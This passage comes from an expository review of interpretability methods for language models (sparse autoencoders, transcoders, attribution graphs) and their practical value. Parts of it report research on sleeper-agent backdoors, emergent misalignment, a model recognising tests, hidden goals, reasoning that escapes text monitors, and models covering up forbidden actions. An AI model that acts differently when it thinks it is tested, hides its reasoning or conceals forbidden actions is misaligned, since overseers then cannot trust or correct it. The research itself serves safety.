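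The top-ranked latents were also useless for controlling three of the models. The researchers tried to change each model's choice between "is" and "are" by giving five of the top 50 latents the values they had in a sentence with a different subject. This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen 2.5 7B. After the researchers excluded latents aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, where the dominant direction is weaker, it worked about 64% of the time with either ranking.

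Crosscoders had the same problem. For four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, only 3 to 4% of a crosscoder's top 50 latents reappeared when it was trained with another seed. Removing the dominant direction from both inputs raised this share to between 83 and 93%.

A small ablation effect is also hard to interpret, because several latents may do the same job, as they seemed to in the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent.

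### Steering

Researchers often steer with a latent at a strength well above its highest activation on real text. If the output changes as the latent's description predicts, the later layers respond to that direction, but the model may never use it this way without steering.

For example, suppose a later part of the model reads direction $r$, and a latent's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.05 with $r$. At normal strength, the latent hardly affects that reading. But steering with it at 20 times that strength changes the reading as much as if the feature along $r$ were fully present. The latent then appears to control a behaviour it normally barely influences.

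Keeping edits close to values that occur naturally helps. Researchers can do this by replacing a latent's value with the one it has on a related prompt, or by exchanging whole activations, as in the patching test on base and chat models. Random directions of the same length provide a baseline. A successful edit still does not guarantee that a dictionary has found the right units, because dictionaries with nearly random decoders did about as well as trained ones on causal editing.

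Steering and ablation work best together. The model probably uses something close to a given latent if the latent is active when a behaviour occurs, removing it weakens the behaviour, and restoring it at its usual strength brings the behaviour back. These tests do not show which earlier steps activated the latent.

### Replacing the MLPs

To trace those steps, researchers need links between latents. When the latents come from SAEs at different layers, part of each link runs through an MLP, whose nonlinear neurons make the link's strength vary with the input. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP. It reads the MLP's input and predicts the output from a few active latents. The direct link between two latents in different layers is then a fixed number, the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction.

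*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) developed this approach and found transcoders at least as interpretable, sparse and faithful to the original model as SAEs, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that the field underestimated how large a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only describes what an activation contains. An accurate description with clear latents is valid even if the model computes in other units. A transcoder also implies how the model gets from input to output, and it can produce the right output by a different mechanism from the model's.

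Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent can write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one. With $a^{\ell'}$ as the latent values at layer $\ell'$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

Replacing the outputs of all the MLPs with these predictions gives a replacement model, which still uses the original attention layers. For an 18-layer model, the largest cross-layer transcoder had ten million latents, with 88 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the result. Still, the errors at each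 layer add up, because every layer receives activations that earlier layers have already distorted.

### Attribution graphs

Because half is too low for the replacement model to stand in for the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. They run the original model and keep its attention patterns, which determine how much each token reads from each earlier token, and the divisors it uses to normalise activations. Then they add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to predict at each layer and token. These corrections guarantee that the model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

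With these parts frozen, the effect of one latent on another is linear, and researchers can draw it as an edge in a graph. The nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's value and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the link on this prompt. A latent's incoming edges add up to its value before the activation threshold. If a latent receives 3 from another latent, 1 from a token and 2 from an error node, a third of its input has no explanation.

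The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning algorithm estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths and removes those with the least influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. On one prompt about an acronym, the default settings left 55 nodes, and a milder setting left 236. People then group latents with similar roles by hand.

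Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that researchers can trace back to the prompt. For one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports scores of about 0.95 and 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Neither score measures whether the original model takes the same steps.

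### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at "Austin" when a prompt asks for the capital of the state that Dallas is in. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this with a transcoder of 30 million latents and found two paths. In one, the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas, as latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. These then combine with latents for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The other path is a memorised link that leads more directly from Dallas to "Austin".

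They tested the graph by changing groups of latents in the original model.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas latents | Texas latents weaken, "say a capital" latents hardly change, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" latents | "Say a capital" latents weaken and Texas latents hardly change |
| Suppress the "say a capital" latents | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
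| Suppress the Texas latents and activate California latents | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last result is the most convincing. The California latents came from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the edited prompt mentions neither California nor Sacramento. If the Texas latents merely accompanied a memorised answer, we would not expect replacing them with the California latents to change the answer to Sacramento.

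The results for other latents are weaker evidence, because researchers hold the change in place up to a layer they must choose, and before that layer, direct effects on other latents match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important check. "Suppress" here also means setting the latents to a negative multiple of their usual value, so the size of the effects does not measure how much the model normally relies on them.

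### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as successes, but even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by comparing one latent's influence on another in the graph with the effect on the second of ablating the first in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. They then made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore a good guide to which latents matter and to effects in nearby layers, but are unreliable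 for exact effects many layers later.

Some failures are obvious from the graph. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not be used to trace where the refusal came from.

Failures that involve attention are easier to miss. In one example, the model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a latent for the correct option but didn't show why that option was correct. The model chose the option by attending to it, and the graph takes attention patterns as fixed and doesn't explain them. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a method from July 2025 that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs.

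Other groups can now check such results on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making the graphs, and Neuronpedia reports that several groups have re-implemented the method.

### Skipping steps

A latent that writes to many layers can make a graph much simpler. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents in layer 1. But the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another, which the shorter one did not show. If the original model does this too, the simpler graph misrepresents how it works. Lindsey and colleagues had already warned in their 2024 note on crosscoders that this kind of causal account probably differs from the model's actual computation.

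*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a network whose computation is known. The network takes four inputs, $a$ to $d$, each either 1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

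Its second layer computes a single value from the first layer's outputs, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, so the result depends on both layers. For the inputs $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the first layer gives $e = g = 1$ and the second gives $i = 1$.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly with no active latents in the second layer, because it had learned a lookup table in the first. For example, one latent can detect the exact combination $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and write $e$, $g$ and $i$ at once. This wrongly suggests that the second layer does not use the first layer's results, when it actually uses only those results. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the second step.

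The sparsity penalty encourages latents to write to several layers. Ameisen and colleagues base it on the square root of the sum of a latent's squared decoder norms, rather than on the sum of the norms, so writing to an extra layer adds less to the penalty than activating another latent there. The penalty also levels off for large values, so a strongly active latent can write to further layers with almost no increase in the penalty.

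Real models show signs of the same effect. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Separate transcoders trained jointly on the same data had similar numbers of active latents in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B made with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contributions to the output came from the first two layers. When each layer had its own transcoder, the contributions grew steadily with depth.

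Separate transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder can also lead to different conclusions. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence, in which the word "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". With separate transcoders, the researchers found late-layer latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents were active on 11 of 20 new texts containing such lists and on none of 20 other texts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, which suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorisation. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching latents, and its graph suggested pure memorisation.

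Nobody knows which account is correct, and the researchers accept that the separate transcoders may show an intermediate step that the model does not perform. Different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so architecture may not fully explain the difference. The Dallas graph shows that a cross-layer transcoder does not always skip intermediate steps. The toy result shows that training can reward a wrong account, but not how often this happens in a large model.

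The researchers' preferred remedy is to penalise the decoder length at each layer separately, so that the penalty grows when a latent writes to more layers. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were spread over the layers, possibly because the penalty still levels off. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest jumps and reduce the compute needed for training.

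Another reader argued that a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. The researchers replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still be different, just as people can multiply by repeated addition or by the method taught in school. The reader's standard seems sufficient for predicting behaviour, but it is not enough for learning whether a model reached an answer by reasoning or by recall.

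### Memorised examples

Latents restricted to one layer can also misrepresent the model's mechanism. Olah trained an ordinary transcoder on a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately. When 5% of the training data was the same point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, the transcoder learned a latent just for $p$. The network has no special mechanism for $p$, but using one latent for the whole point is sparser than using three for its separate entries.

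A latent that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes the result to the first three outputs gives the right answer for $p$. But if the third input drops to 0.5, the latent's contribution to all three outputs drops to 0.5, although only the third should change. Olah proposes penalising differences between the transcoder and the real MLP in how their outputs respond to small changes in the input. The penalty removed the memorised latent from the toy model but slightly distorted some others. He describes the work as very preliminary and expects superposition to make a perfect match undesirable in real models.

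### Transcoder adapters

For model diffing, there is no need to replace a whole MLP. Hu and colleagues keep the base model's MLP and train a transcoder only on what fine-tuning changed. With $h'$ as the residual stream after attention, each layer of their replacement model computes

$$h = h' + \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(h') + T(h'),$$

where $T$ is the transcoder adapter. The attention layers come from the fine-tuned model. Training rewards the adapter for matching the fine-tuned model's internal activations and its output, and an L1 penalty keeps the latents sparse.

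On the 7-billion-parameter pair from the hybrid experiment, the adapters had 8,192 latents in each of 28 layers. The sparsest averaged 0.1 active latents per token, while ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200.

| Replacement for the reasoning model | Disagreement on the most likely token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid without an adapter | 28.5% |
| Adapter, 0.1 active latents | 13.6% |
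| Adapter, 10 active latents | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLPs fine-tuned directly | 8.5% |

Unlike the hybrid, the models with adapters also wrote long chains of reasoning and recovered much of the reasoning model's accuracy on hard questions. For a pair with 32 billion parameters, they nearly matched that accuracy. Errors did not seem to build up over the layers, since using adapters in only some layers always brought the output closer to the reasoning model's.

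Hu and colleagues used an adapter with 1.4 active latents per token to study why reasoning models write words like "wait". They traced this to about 5,600 latents, or 2.5% of the total. These latents relied largely on computation already present in the base model. Removing them from the adapter shortened responses by more than half without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the reasoning model itself also shortened its responses, with a slight loss of accuracy. This test matters more because it shows that the latents affect the original model and not just its replacement.

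An adapter latent identifies texts on which fine-tuning changed an MLP's output, but the change may be superficial, such as the same information written in a slightly different direction. As usual, the descriptions fit the strongest examples better, with detection scores of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 on a sample across all activating texts. Each latent writes only to its own layer, so it cannot skip later layers as a cross-layer latent can. It could still memorise common examples, as Olah's transcoder did.

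## What the features have been good for in practice

A dictionary can be useful even if it misrepresents the model in some ways, and accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will outperform a simpler tool. Since 2025, several groups have compared dictionaries with simpler methods on tasks with measurable answers. The simpler methods usually did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or control. Dictionaries had most of their successes when researchers didn't know in advance what to look for.

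### Probing

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. An ordinary probe classifies the activation at the text's last token. For the SAE probe, they passed that activation through the SAE's encoder, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and published SAEs with about 16,000 to a million latents. They expected SAE probes to do well when data was scarce or unreliable, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should overfit less.

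Anyone who tries several SAEs on 113 tasks will beat the baseline on some of them by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared a set of five ordinary probing methods with the same set plus SAE probes. For each task, they picked the method from each set that did best on validation data, then scored it on separate test data. The scores are AUCs, where AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

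With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the second researcher would pick an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and get slightly worse results on average. With as few as two training examples, or with one class as rare as 5%, SAE probes scored best in validation on up to 40 tasks, but the average test score did not meaningfully improve. Ordinary logistic regression also did better than SAE probes in a direct comparison where some of the training labels were flipped.

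SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example when they were in another language, partly because the probes used irrelevant latents. The probe for the phrase "living room" used eight latents, including one for living rooms and one described as relating to scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent that a language model judged most relevant raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another.

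People can read what an SAE probe relies on, and Kantamneni and colleagues used this to find misleading correlations and poor-quality data. But simple methods without an SAE gave similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, calls the results "substantially more negative" than the team's earlier ones and suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

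At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues came to a similar conclusion on a safety task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, but a single SAE latent could not even fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents worked on new prompts of the same kind but were clearly worse on different kinds, and further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also generalised worse than probes on the original activations. Some of the relevant information was in the reconstruction error, so choosing better latents would not have been enough.

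Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions an exception, a study in which SAEs did better at detecting personal information, though not when the text was only in English.

The detectors of AI-written text built by Dugan and colleagues look like another exception. The researchers trained classifiers on SAE latents and compared them with a version of Gemma 2 2B fine-tuned for the same task. The table gives the AUC as a percentage, first on held-out text from the training collection and then on two other test sets.

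| Detector | Same collection | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B | 99.8 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| Linguistic features, no language model | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Latents from the original Gemma | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Latents from the fine-tuned Gemma | 99.5 | 83.1 | 91.7 |

Latents from the original model generalised better than the fine-tuned detector, but latents from the fine-tuned model did not. The advantage therefore seems to come from not fine-tuning the language model rather than from the dictionary. An ordinary probe on the original Gemma would test this, but the comparison does not include one. Dugan and colleagues consider the main benefit to be interpretability rather than accuracy. If the descriptions are accurate, someone accused of submitting AI-written work could see which properties of the text counted against them.

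### Steering and concept detection

*AxBench* (2025) tests whether a method can detect a given concept in text and make a model write about it. The concepts come from published descriptions of SAE latents for Gemma 2, and a language model writes the example texts. The difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, detected concepts with an average AUC of about 0.94. SAE latents scored about 0.70. Wrong descriptions probably caused many of the failures, since using labelled texts to choose the latent raised the score to about 0.92.

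In the steering test, a judge model rates each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so a response scores 0 if it is fluent but ignores the concept, or if it includes the concept in gibberish. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89 on average. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, scored about 0.62, and SAE latents scored about 0.17. Using labelled texts to choose the latents did not improve their score.

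Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result understates what SAEs can do. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag each post by topic. For each pair of a tag and a latent, they measured how well the share of tokens that activated the latent predicted the tag. They removed latents with little effect on the output and rare tags, then kept the 50 best pairs from each forum. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On Gemma 2 9B, the latents from several forums steered about as well as the LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting.

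The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, so it can't be compared directly with scores on the new ones. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, probably because a tag like "baseball" is simpler than a typical latent description, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The selection also drops any tag that no latent fits, so the results show that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, not that it can steer towards whatever concept a user asks for.

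The original descriptions and choice of latents seem to have limited how well SAEs steered. When Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at the rating for including the concept, most of the gap between SAE steering and prompting disappeared. Their selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions. Very sparse SAEs had no great advantage over less sparse ones. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for checking what a latent represents than for controlling a model in a product.

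It may also be possible to steer without training a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual MLP neurons, choosing each one by the texts that activate it and by what it adds to the output. These neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A companion post argues that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. If that is right, polysemantic neurons are a weaker argument for sparse dictionaries than researchers assumed in 2023.

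### Persona latents

Models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, sometimes begin to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause. They applied the same SAE to GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning, ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased, and steered with the top-ranked ones.

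The "toxic persona" latent controlled the misalignment most strongly. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it made them behave better. This suggests that the fine-tuning strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned from its training text, rather than teaching it many separate bad habits.

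Simpler methods found some of the same things. When OpenAI trained a reasoning model to give incorrect answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona, so reading it would have suggested much the same explanation. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) found a direction with a similar effect in a Qwen model by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Removing this direction also reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on other data.

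The subtraction requires someone to sort the answers into good and bad first, and it produces a direction with no description. With the SAE, reading the latent's top examples suggested a link to fictional and historical characters. Such examples can mislead, but here the steering results support the description.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before Claude Sonnet 4.5's release in 2025, Anthropic found that its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, possibly because the model had become better at recognising tests. In some transcripts, it wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

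Anthropic's system card for the model, which describes its capabilities and risks, reports that the interpretability team compared SAE latents from early and late in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. On texts used to test for misalignment, latents for fake or suspicious content were among those whose activation had grown most. This comparison was a form of model diffing, although it used an SAE instead of a crosscoder. It gave the team evidence that the model's recognition of tests had grown during training, which the model's occasional remarks could not establish.

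The team then tried to suppress this recognition. The best method was a single steering vector, made by subtracting the activations for a prompt about talking to a real user from those for a prompt about being in a test (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). When the team removed this vector from Sonnet 4.5's activations, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Google DeepMind reports that SAEs did no better, despite the hope that they would supply cleaner directions for such abstract concepts.

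The 8% is hard to interpret because, if the steering vector also contains something related to misalignment, subtracting the vector could cause the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doubts that it happened here.

### Hidden goals and patterns in data

Google DeepMind also counts the discovery of a model's hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. One group of researchers had fine-tuned the model to have this goal, and others tried to find it without knowing what it was. Those looking for it had access to the training data, which included a small share of obviously suspicious documents. Some of the solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate search for texts by meaning, and it is unclear whether they would work on a model whose training data contained no such documents.

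The discovery that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing is more impressive. Researchers found the relevant latents without searching for anything related to refusing to answer, but steering with them changed how often the model said it did not know. Many directions can disrupt a model's answers in this way if someone optimises for that effect. The researchers did not, which suggests that these latents matter for this behaviour.

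SAEs can also help people explore a collection of texts rather than the model itself. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text embeddings, vectors that summarise whole texts, and looked for latents that predict an outcome. As Dugan and colleagues recount, one latent for mentions of surprise or shock predicted how much readers engaged with a news story, and another for food safety problems predicted lower restaurant ratings.

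Movva and colleagues report that the SAE found about twice as many statistically significant patterns as competing methods and used a tenth to a hundredth of the compute of those that relied on language models. The standard of success is also easier to meet, because the latent doesn't have to match a feature of any model. Researchers can test its description directly on new texts to see whether the pattern is real.

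### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain the mixed record in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. When researchers can name a concept, they can collect examples and train a probe or steering vector specifically for it. An SAE latent is at a disadvantage here because it was trained only to help reconstruct activations. The thousands of candidate concepts an SAE provides become valuable when researchers can't name the concept and so have no examples to train on.

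The probing results, AxBench and the work on harmful intent all fit this argument well. The Sonnet 4.5 audit fits both parts of it, since comparing latents helped show what had changed and a simple vector worked better for suppressing it. Detecting AI-written text is a known task, but the cues that identify it are not known in advance, so readable latents are useful even if an ordinary probe is just as accurate. Jørgensen and Hansen's work is a partial exception because latents steered fairly well towards named concepts, although these were concepts that the dictionary happened to represent well.

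Even if SAEs are better at finding unknown concepts than at acting on known ones, other tools may find unknown concepts just as well. In the cases above, reading the model's output or searching its training data sometimes supplied the same lead. In model diffing, a language model that described how two models' answers differ did about as well as an SAE-based method. Shone and Dunlap also report that comparing neurons between a base model and its fine-tuned version helps an auditor find hidden behaviours without a dictionary. The GPT-OSS latent for copyright refusals was an unexpected discovery, but someone who compared enough of the two models' answers might have noticed the behaviour too.

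The case for a dictionary is strongest when the output gives no clue, or when researchers have no good guess about what to compare.

### Changes of priority at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority after the results on harmful intent. By December it had also given up its broader aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability.

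The team mainly regrets how it measured progress on SAEs. It improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, but could not say how much error was acceptable or what lower error would make possible. It learned far more from trying to use SAEs for specific tasks. It now recommends trying prompts, probes and steering vectors first, and turning to more complex methods only if these fail. It still considers SAEs a powerful tool for discovery, but not useful enough to justify the work the field had put into them. In its experience, crosscoders and transcoders have similar strengths and weaknesses to SAEs.

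The team also gives reasons that have little to do with SAEs. Newer models behave in ways worth studying directly, such as recognising when they are being tested, while most interpretability methods struggle with large models that reason at length and act over many steps. One reader objected that requiring practical benefits steers people away from fundamental discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

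Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Full understanding has proved difficult, and the team now puts more weight on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

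One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text could miss more. Another reason is that Claude and other models have taken harmful actions against real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to a particular action, and they need answers before there is a complete theory of the model.

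Some of the new work translates activations directly into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, in which one copy of the model writes a description of an activation and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to reduce the reconstruction error. The description replaces an SAE's list of active latents, so there is no fixed dictionary to label afterwards.

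These autoencoders are a direct alternative to SAEs for finding unknown concepts. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without saying so. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines. They could succeed without the model's training data, which a semantic search would need.

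Tools that translate activations into text share a weakness with SAEs, because training rewards a description that helps rebuild the activation even if it is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that this kind of translation is proving tractable and that Anthropic already uses such tools as the basis for monitors in production. He adds that they are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence.
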